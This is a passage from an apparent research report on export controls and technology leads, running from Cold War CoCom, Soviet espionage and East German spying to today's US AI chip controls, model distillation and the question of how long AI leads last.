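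Cappiello argues that the two sides' policies worked together. The Soviet leadership turned away from its own research within months of the United States deciding to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. If she is right, allowing some sales may have helped to preserve the Western lead by tempting the Soviet Union to depend on older Western technology. The National Academies panel similarly concluded that reliance on generally outdated Western equipment may have kept the Soviet Union behind in computing or even widened the gap.

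The controls could have caused roughly two or three of the seven or eight years of the Ryad delay. This estimate assumes that, without them, Western firms would have sold a complete computer factory in 1967 and that it would have taken three years to get working. Production could then have started in 1970 instead of 1972 or 1973. The figure could be lower, because the Soviet leadership might not have wanted to depend on a Western supplier. It could be higher if Western sales in the early 1960s would have led to an earlier start.

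Most likely, planning and low priority opened most of the gap before 1967, and copying then kept it from closing. Controls probably added to the lag but were not the main cause.

### Farewell and the Soviet collection programme

The Soviet Union had run spies inside the Manhattan Project, and during the Cold War it built a much larger organisation to get Western technology. Ministries sent requests for particular machines and documents to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials). The VPK passed the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies, and could pay for them from a fund of about half a billion roubles. It approved more than 50,000 roubles for documents on the American space shuttle's control system.

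Western governments learned the details from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence codenamed "Farewell". In 1981 he began passing the French thousands of pages on the collection programme. The National Academies panel summarised what they showed for 1976 to 1980:

- The programme fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests, about half of the total.
- Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70 per cent of these.
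- About 70 per cent of the items were subject to Western export controls.
- The savings in research costs for the two ministries that benefited most came to about $800 million, or over 100,000 years of scientific work.

The panel warned that the officials who wrote these reports may have exaggerated their success. A request also counted as satisfied once someone obtained the item, even if no factory ever used it.

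The share of items under export control was apparently about the same from 1981 to 1985, even though the West had tightened its controls. So the tighter controls did not push Soviet collectors towards uncontrolled goods. They may still have made each item slower and more expensive to get, which the share does not measure.

Many goods reached the Soviet Union through front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one point reportedly had more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. In 1983 his companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers, which the Soviet Union wanted for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it reached the Soviet Union.

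The Soviet buyers also competed with one another. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer and bid up its price.

In 1987 the National Academies panel reported that senior intelligence officials considered espionage the most valuable way for the Soviet military to acquire technology, followed by illegal diversion of controlled goods. Export controls could do little about espionage. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), from a second National Academies panel, found that diversions and legal purchases in countries outside CoCom accounted for most successful acquisitions by 1990. By then, much of what the Soviet Union needed was civilian equipment with military uses, which it could get more cheaply through trade.

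### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

The most notorious violation involved machines for making ship propellers. Enemies can detect a submarine by the noise of its propeller, and a more accurately shaped propeller is quieter. According to the second panel, the Soviet Union acquired several computer-controlled milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, in late 1983 and early 1984. The machines could move along nine axes, so they could cut complicated curves. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the controls and software.

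CoCom's rules prohibited the sale. Galeev and Sastry report that Japan's trade ministry had registered the machines as older models that the rules didn't cover, while Norway's had listed their controls as spare parts for a civilian facility. This shows how much CoCom depended on officials who had only an exporter's description to go by.

When the sale became public in 1987, it caused outrage in Washington, where many politicians already resented Japanese competition. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred its parent company from American government contracts for the same period. (Galeev and Sastry write that the United States banned all Toshiba products, which is too broad.)

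The 1991 panel accepted the official view that the machines let the Soviet Union mass-produce quieter propellers, and that these made its submarines and surface ships much harder to detect. Critics pointed out that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1970s, before the machines arrived. The Soviet navy also had another reason to make them quieter, because John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union for nearly two decades, had probably helped it learn how easily the Americans could track them. Norwegian police later reported that other West European firms had sold the Soviets similar machines in earlier years.

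The critics' point about timing does not show how much the new machines helped, because a submarine's engines and pumps make noise as well as its propeller. If the Soviets had already quietened the engines and pumps, the propeller may have been the main remaining source of noise, and the machines could have made a large difference. They would have helped much less if the engines and pumps were still louder than the propeller. The navies that could measure this kept their recordings secret. The machines probably made good propellers faster and easier to produce, but the sale is unlikely to account for most of the improvement in Soviet submarines.

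### What East German spies were worth

The best measurement of how much stolen technology helped comes from East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the information that informants in the West sent to the Stasi, the East German security ministry, between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without this espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 40 per cent, for example, would have been just under 35 per cent.

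The data come from a Stasi database that survived the fall of the regime largely by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), an earlier draft of the study, describes 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date, the informant's code name and a list of keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match each piece to an industry. According to their appendix, "electronics", "microelectronics" and "software" were among the most common keywords, each appearing around 10,000 times.

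They then calculated total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, for each industry in both countries. In simplified form, their method was:

G = ln(West German productivity) − ln(East German productivity)

Change in G = β·(information received earlier) + controls + ε

G is the productivity gap in one industry. The control variables include research in both countries and the initial gap. β was negative, as expected if espionage helped East Germany catch up.

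The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway. To reduce this problem, the economists ran one test using only informants who were already active at the start of the period and another using the sudden loss of an informant. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. They also tested whether the spying affected the gap between West Germany and other developed countries that did not receive the information, and found no effect.

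Most of the gains came from a small number of high-quality items, and the gains were largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. A factory that can almost make a product can use a stolen document to solve the last few problems. This pattern fits the view in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a DTIC-held report on Soviet technology policy, that what matters most in the long run is whether the receiving country can absorb imported technology, spread it and build on it.

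The estimate changed between versions. The June 2017 draft found that the average gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, while another draft, Meyersson and Glitz (2017), put the increase at 9.5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with the published 13.3 per cent because they use different units, but they show that the result depends on choices in the analysis.

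Espionage also harmed East Germany, because it tended to replace the country's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, cited in the draft, judged the Stasi's technical espionage a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. The economists disagree, since productivity rose on balance. In electronics, though, the draft puts the West German lead at 416 per cent in 1989 even with all the stolen information. Without it, the lead would have been 562 per cent.

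This study compares East Germany under CoCom with and without spies, so it measures what spying gained East Germany, not how much the embargo delayed it. Estimating that delay would require knowing how East Germany would have done with free access to Western goods and experts. Still, the result shows that some of the information the West was withholding was valuable.

### Did CoCom work?

Galeev and Sastry say that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes," worked, despite the smuggling. The West did keep its lead. The 1987 panel thought the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technologies, and the 1991 panel still put it at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key areas. By the Pentagon's assessment, the United States was ahead in 13 of 20 military-related fields in 1986 and in 15 of 20 in 1990. (One of the two extra fields was power sources, which the Pentagon had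 redefined in the meantime.)

Many exporters thought CoCom mainly cost them business. American firms complained of long delays and believed that French, West German and Japanese competitors faced looser rules. A draft government report found that CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American cases that required it. In 1978 President Carter stopped Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, and a French firm eventually got the contract. The United States blocked that sale unilaterally, so the lost contract is better evidence against acting alone than against CoCom.

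CoCom formally refused only $24 million in sales in 1976 and $19 million in 1977. But exporters withdrew requests worth another $187 million in 1976, and nobody knows how many sales they never attempted.

Both views could be true, since export controls can delay a rival and also cost exporters money. It is harder to know how much of the Western lead would have existed without CoCom. A 1985 Pentagon study tried to estimate how much Western technology had saved the Soviet Union and what it cost the West to respond, but the 1987 panel found the study's method and conclusions unconvincing.

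Comparing weapons with civilian technology is more informative. CoCom's members were strictest about weapons, yet the 1987 panel found that many Soviet weapons in the field were as modern as Western ones. The Soviet Union was further behind in civilian industries, where the controls were looser. If the embargo had been the main cause of the lag, one would expect the Soviet Union to have been further behind in weapons. The comparison doesn't isolate the embargo's effect, because the Soviet military had first claim on money, scientists and stolen technology. But it suggests that CoCom could not hold back a field that the Soviet leadership prioritized enough.

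Legal imports provide similar evidence. Time reported that Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, bought two American Univac computers in 1975 to handle reservations on international flights. Some years later it still had no computer system for domestic flights. The airline had obtained modern machines despite CoCom, but their use had not spread far.

A better test would compare controlled and uncontrolled technologies that mattered equally to the Soviet leadership. If CoCom was effective, the Soviet Union should have fallen further behind in the controlled ones. Without that comparison, the evidence supports a modest effect. The embargo made some equipment slower and more expensive to get, and it probably did the most harm where the Soviets needed Western machines for mass production.

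The 1987 panel still saw a legitimate need for controls, but it thought that even an influx of Western technology was unlikely to narrow the gap substantially as long as the West kept innovating rapidly. On that view, the Western lead depended mainly on how fast Western firms improved their products, so controls that deprived those firms of sales and research money could weaken the lead they were supposed to protect.

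## What is withheld in AI today and how far ahead the leaders are

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them, much as CoCom once restricted computers and machine tools. American AI companies also choose to withhold the weights of their best models, most of their training methods and, from some customers, the models themselves. China has responded by building its own chips and restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs.

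### Chips and chipmaking machines

Developers train a leading AI model on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. To print the finest circuits efficiently, a chipmaker needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost over $100 million each. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, which makes them a tighter chokepoint than any Groves had in uranium.

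In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling these machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), an article by the historian Chris Miller, SMIC would otherwise have received its first one in 2019. Controls on AI chips themselves followed in 2022. These are the main American steps since then:

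| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers |
| October 2023 | Revised controls on chips and equipment |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on equipment, and new ones on the high-speed memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips and a control on model weights, neither of which the government enforced |
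| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for sales of some older AI chips to China |
| November 2026 | Controls on data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the American export controls on chips and chipmaking tools. It issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the part on chips a year later. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar controls on chipmaking tools soon after the first American rule.

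The biggest reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Until then, the government had by default refused licences for these sales. Under the rule, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

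In May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or roughly 750,000 in all. None had arrived, and one source said the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so China, the follower, was turning away a chip that the US, the leader, had agreed to sell.

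### Smuggling, renting and Chinese-made chips

Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. The most direct is to buy banned chips through intermediaries. Miller reports in AI Frontiers that a shell company working with Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC until 2024. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Lutnick was in charge of the controls, so he had reason to present them as effective, and Chinese output has probably grown since. But if his figure is roughly right, Huawei got many more chips by deception than it could make in a year.

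Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), reports that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset set off a scandal at Nvidia. Members of both parties in Congress are now pushing for stricter controls.

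A Chinese company can also rent the chips it cannot import. Until recently the controls mostly applied to where a chip was shipped, so the company could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its work on the latest Nvidia hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. (The agency now writes "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI".)

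Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a small number for training a leading model. The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips among them. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if the data centre later takes on such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

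The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American-owned or pre-approved buyers. Chips used only to recommend products or content are exempt from the limit on renting. The agency will decide applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the rule could amount to a near-ban or add little more than paperwork.

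Over the longer term, China is trying to build the machines it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The engineers' role resembles Samuel Slater's in Rhode Island, but a lithography machine needs exceptionally precise mirrors and lenses from specialist suppliers, so a few experienced people cannot recreate it from memory.

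### Did the United States put export controls on AI models?

It did so twice, and neither control is still in force.

The first came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025. It covered the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) sets out the test:

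- The developer had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model.
- The model had taken more computing to train than the most powerful model with published weights.

Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, which the agency would normally refuse unless the destination was in a group of favoured countries. The agency believed that no existing model met the test. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

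The second control was a government order on 12 June 2026 for Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with extra safeguards). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it shut off both models for everyone.

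Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government believed it had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. In Anthropic's view, the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the order, 18 days after issuing it. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic agreed in return to steps that included looking for security risks and reporting malicious use to the government.

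The order is a poor test of whether withholding a model preserves a lead, because it responded to the risk of hacking, applied to British users as much as Chinese ones, and lasted less than three weeks. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), but that was a request, not an export control.

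As of early December 2026, the export rules contain no control specifically for model weights, but they still affect models indirectly through chips. In Holland & Knight's reading, the new limit on renting can apply when a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it.

### What companies withhold, and how rivals get it

Companies were keeping their methods secret before the government took an interest. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the training method, partly because of competition. Other leading American companies now publish little about how they train their best models, and they keep the weights on computers they control. Customers send questions to the model and receive only its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer this service in China.

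A British mill owner who sold yarn revealed very little about the machine that spun it, but an AI company reveals more when it sells access to a model, because a rival can use the answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The rival can do this without seeing the weights, by opening accounts, sending large numbers of carefully chosen questions, and training its own model to answer them in the same way.

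In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled its models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Both developers compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the resulting models improved. Distillation also requires a capable starting model, chips and good engineers.

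A company that distils has to wait for the leader's model, as the Soviet Union had to wait for IBM's computers before copying them in its Ryad series. The wait is much shorter for distillation because no factory has to learn to make new parts.

People also carry knowledge between companies and countries, both legally and illegally. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Ordinary hiring is probably more important, but nobody can measure how much knowledge it transfers. American laboratories also depend on foreigners. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. If a government tried to stop skilled people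 from leaving, as the British Parliament did in 1719, it might find that many of them were foreigners who could return home.

Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

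### China's controls on minerals

China has a stronger position in several materials than the United States has in chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025 it put export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and widened them that October. The shares below are for 2025 and come from The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), except the rare earth share, which comes from Graylin and Rosenwasser.

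| Material | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Gallium (primary, low purity) | 99% |
| Rare earths (refining) | About 90% |
| Natural graphite | About 80% |
| Antimony (mining) | 36% |

The Combined Development Trust had to buy other countries' ore to keep it from the Soviet Union. China already has the mines and refineries, so it can refuse to sell. Its hold on gallium and rare earths depends mainly on processing. Other countries have the raw materials but would need years to build plants, which might lose money if China then resumed cheap exports.

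So far China has used these controls mainly as a bargaining tool. After Trump and Xi Jinping reached a trade truce in late October 2025, China suspended its ban for a year, along with the controls it had added that month. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of the ban to 27 January 2027, while the pause on the October rare-earth controls runs to 10 January. An analyst quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to American military users remains.

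The Straits Times reports that China's mineral controls helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war. There is little sign that they have slowed American AI. They may have a larger effect on American chip controls, because each new restriction now risks a cut in mineral supplies. China's Commerce Ministry has already threatened countermeasures if the United States goes ahead with the rule on rented computing.

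### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leaders. Its estimate covered only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

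Neither figure measures how far China is behind the United States. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, and companies in both countries make both kinds. The British institute tested two models on one kind of work. A model can also be close to the leader on the tested tasks and further behind on others, especially if its developer trained it with the test in mind.

Both estimates also depend on the models that outsiders can test, and developers may keep a finished model to themselves for months. In symbols like those for the atomic bomb:

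True lag = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it immediately. The releases are four months apart, but the Chinese company reached the same ability seven months after the American one. If the Chinese company had also held its model back for three months, the gap between releases would have matched the seven-month lag.

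American companies probably hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to a group of partners because of the model's hacking abilities, whereas a Chinese company trying to win users with a free model has good reason to publish quickly. Published estimates of the Chinese lag are therefore more likely to be too short than too long, though outsiders don't know the holding times well enough to correct them.

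AI also has a gap between a first working copy and production at scale, as the spinning jenny and nuclear warheads did to a large degree. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. A laboratory can train a model four months behind the leader's and still be unable to serve as many users or run as many experiments for its next model. No published estimate of this lag in capacity is as careful as the test-based estimates of the lag in model performance.

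### The dispute over the chip controls

Miller argues in AI Frontiers that the controls gave the United States a commanding lead in computing power. He thinks that if SMIC had received EUV machines from 2019, the Chinese government would have funded it and it would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Instead, China remained a marginal producer, and Huawei sold almost no AI computing abroad. The only foreign deal Miller could find was one to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it.

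But he concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, which were then fairly evenly matched with American models on standard tests. He expected any effect to show up more in how widely Chinese companies could deploy their models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go further in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. They think denial may have helped China catch up faster by forcing its companies to develop cheaper methods and a domestic supply chain. They point out that the gap in models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of traffic among the top models in 2026.

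The OpenRouter figure shows that many developers like cheap models they can run themselves, but not that the controls made those models better. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, since Chinese companies could have used the same efficient methods on more and better chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were.

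The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model a day after the order to Anthropic, and Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat this release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model long before the order, though it could have changed its advertising in a day.

Their argument is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese laboratories. Beijing held up hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong to protect the market for domestic chips, and it would have had less reason to do so if it had trusted American supplies to continue. Some British industrialists feared that Britain's ban would likewise spur foreigners to greater efforts. China's efforts could eventually make the chip controls useless, but in the meantime its laboratories have to work with fewer or worse chips.

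Both sides could therefore be partly right. The controls may have held back Chinese chipmaking since 2019, left Chinese models only slightly behind American ones, and pushed China into building an industry that will not need American chips in the 2030s.

### Why the delay is still unknown

As with the atomic bomb, the delay that denial caused depends on how far behind the follower would have been anyway. If Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up with the Americans, the controls account for the whole lag of about four to seven months, plus any correction for unreleased models. They account for more only if China would have been ahead. If China would have been three months behind anyway, they account for one to four months, and if the Lawfare argument is right, they could even have sped up Chinese development. The published lags therefore give a rough upper limit on the delay for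 models, but not its actual size.

The delay in chipmaking is easier to see and much longer. SMIC was about to receive an EUV machine in 2019, and China may not make chips with its own EUV machines until 2028 or 2030. By then it would have gone without EUV for roughly a decade, mostly because the Dutch refused to sell. But SMIC can still make some advanced chips with older machines, so the lack of EUV does not put Chinese AI a decade behind.

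The two figures are hard to connect because nobody has a good estimate of how much a given shortage of chips lowers model quality. Better training methods and distillation can make up for some of the shortage. Chinese companies have also left some of their chips unused. Miller cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be idle, often in badly run data centres that state-owned companies had built. If that was even half true, poor management wasted a good deal of the computing power that the controls were supposed to limit.

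The controls applied to all Chinese developers at once, so there is no obvious comparison group among them. Juhász could compare French departments because the blockade hit some harder than others. The chip rules have also changed nearly every year, and smuggling and renting weakened each version by an unknown amount. American companies were spending far more on computing than Chinese ones, and they would have done much of that without the controls.

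The November 2026 rule might allow a comparison more like Juhász's. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, or until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on rented chips abroad, while others mostly use chips at home. If the government refuses most of the licences and the developers that rely on chips abroad then fall behind the others, the gap would roughly show how much losing the computing power held them back. However, developers that expect a refusal may move their work before the deadline, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

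## Do the historical cases show that AI leads will be short?

Nobody yet knows how much the chip controls have delayed China, so people who want to forecast AI leads often turn to older technologies. Kokotajlo (2019), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, described an argument he had heard several times. On this view AI will advance steadily across many projects, as industry did during the Industrial Revolution, and trade and theft will carry each advance from one project to the others. No project will therefore get far enough ahead to dominate. Combined with the cases of textiles, uranium and computers, the argument has three premises:

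1. Leaders have guarded important technologies before, and followers reproduced them within years or at most a few decades.
2. Followers caught up by spying, hiring, buying and doing their own research, and they can do all of these in AI.
3. Nothing about AI will close off these methods or make a short lead decisive.

The conclusion is that AI leads will be short and will not matter much.

How long a lead lasts and how much it matters are separate questions. A lead of a few months could be long enough to do something irreversible, and a twenty-year lead in weaving cloth might change little outside the cloth trade. The range "years or a few decades" is also very loose. The spinning jenny reached France after about 7 years, and woollen machinery took roughly 15 to 25 years to reach Verviers. Even 7 years would be an extremely long lead in AI, so the historical cases could show that leads end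 without showing that AI leads will be short.

### Lags in past technology races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected some faster examples in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six technologies that both Cold War superpowers thought strategically important, and estimated how long the second country took to follow the first:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
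| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

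The average lead is about 26 months. The figure for the fusion bomb is consistent with counting to the Soviet test of a two-stage bomb in November 1955. Counting instead to the Soviet test of a layered device in August 1953 would shorten that lead to nine months.

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. But all six of his cases were races between two superpowers with large programmes of their own. The first American astronaut flew a month after Yuri Gagarin mostly because the United States had been preparing for years, rather than because it copied the Soviet Union. China first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. China today has strong AI laboratories, so in this respect it is more like the United States in 1961 than China in 1961.

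The choice of cases can also make leads look shorter than they were, because a list of famous races tends to leave out technologies that rivals never copied. Suppose rivals copied ten of twenty guarded technologies within five years and never copied the other ten. A list containing only the first ten would show an average lag of under five years, even though half of the leads never ended. Rivals do sometimes fail to catch up. The Soviet Union built its first computer only two years after Britain and copied the IBM 360 within eight years, but it never caught up with current Western computers.

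Some much older monopolies lasted far longer. According to Bostrom, China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans needed about a thousand years to learn to make porcelain. Knowledge travelled slowly then, so these cases are weak evidence about AI, whose researchers can read each other's papers on the day they appear.

His closest parallel to AI research is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency worked out the main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Although the secret held, the monopoly ended within a few years because academics working on the same problem discovered the ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. Others could also independently discover a new way of training AI models, although testing it may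 take thousands of chips.

### Are modern technologies harder to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that copying weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century. They say a follower gains from copying only if it can easily build up the industry needed to use a foreign design and the leader's know-how spreads easily. They think both conditions held for battleships. In 1905 the Japanese navy relied mostly on British-made warships, but by 1912–13 Japan was commissioning two that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

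Combat aircraft have become far more complicated, going from hundreds of components in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of pairs of components that could clash grows roughly with the square of the number of components, from about 45,000 pairs for 300 components to about 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Much of their knowledge of how to do this is tacit and held by large organisations rather than by individuals a rival could hire.

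Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's copying of the British *Dreadnought* battleship before the First World War with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany quickly closed the gap despite considerable obstacles, while China struggled even with the help of global trade and extensive cyber espionage. In a shorter version for The Washington Post, they note that the last 10 per cent of the work on the F-117, an earlier American stealth aircraft, accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. A country that steals most of the plans may therefore still have much of the work to do. However, they accept that one stolen detail could be decisive for a country already close to finishing.

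In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a critic objected that the *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research. If so, the contrast may have more to do with the kind of invention than with the century. The critic also noted that many industrial countries have acquired cruise and ballistic missiles. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China was also behind in jet engines and aerospace software, so its difficulties went well beyond stealth.

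The American F-22 is usually said to have entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, a lead of about 12 years. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that a second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35A, is in low-rate production and that China may come to build more stealth fighters each year than the United States. It is less clear that China's perform as well as American ones. Even if they do, 12 years is a long time to catch up for a country with a booming economy and stolen data.

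Gilli and Gilli's argument fits chipmaking well, as China's slow progress towards its own EUV machine suggests, but it fits AI models badly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A Chinese laboratory can apparently match an American model in months, though it uses chips that Chinese factories may not be able to equal for years.

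### Chips compared with uranium

The Combined Development Trust's failure to keep uranium from the Soviet Union might suggest that chip controls will fail too. But chips differ from uranium in ways that mostly favour the leader:

| | Uranium, 1945–1949 | Advanced AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few known rich mines, but usable ore in many countries | TSMC makes most of the chips, and only ASML sells EUV machines |
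| Substitutes | Poorer ore, at a higher price | Older, smuggled, rented or Chinese-made chips, and more efficient training |
| Amount needed | A fixed quantity for the first bomb | A growing quantity to keep up with the leader |
| How to increase supply | Prospecting and mining | Building one of the world's most difficult industries |

A lucky seizure in Germany may have supplied all the uranium the Soviet Union needed for its first two reactors, but a Chinese company can't keep up with the best American models by obtaining one shipment of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold each year. If a follower smuggles in a tenth as much computing power as the leader has, and the leader's supply grows at that rate, those chips will equal 3 per cent of the leader's supply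 after one year and less than 1 per cent after two.

A follower also needs fewer chips over time to reach a given level of ability. According to Egan, better methods halve the computing needed to train an equally good model about every eight months. After two years, a follower could use its old chips to train a model that would originally have taken eight times as many. Denying chips therefore works better for keeping a follower behind the frontier than for permanently keeping it from any particular ability.

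How well the controls work also depends on enforcement. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, mentions that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The Soviet Union never had to smuggle uranium on that scale because it could mine its own.

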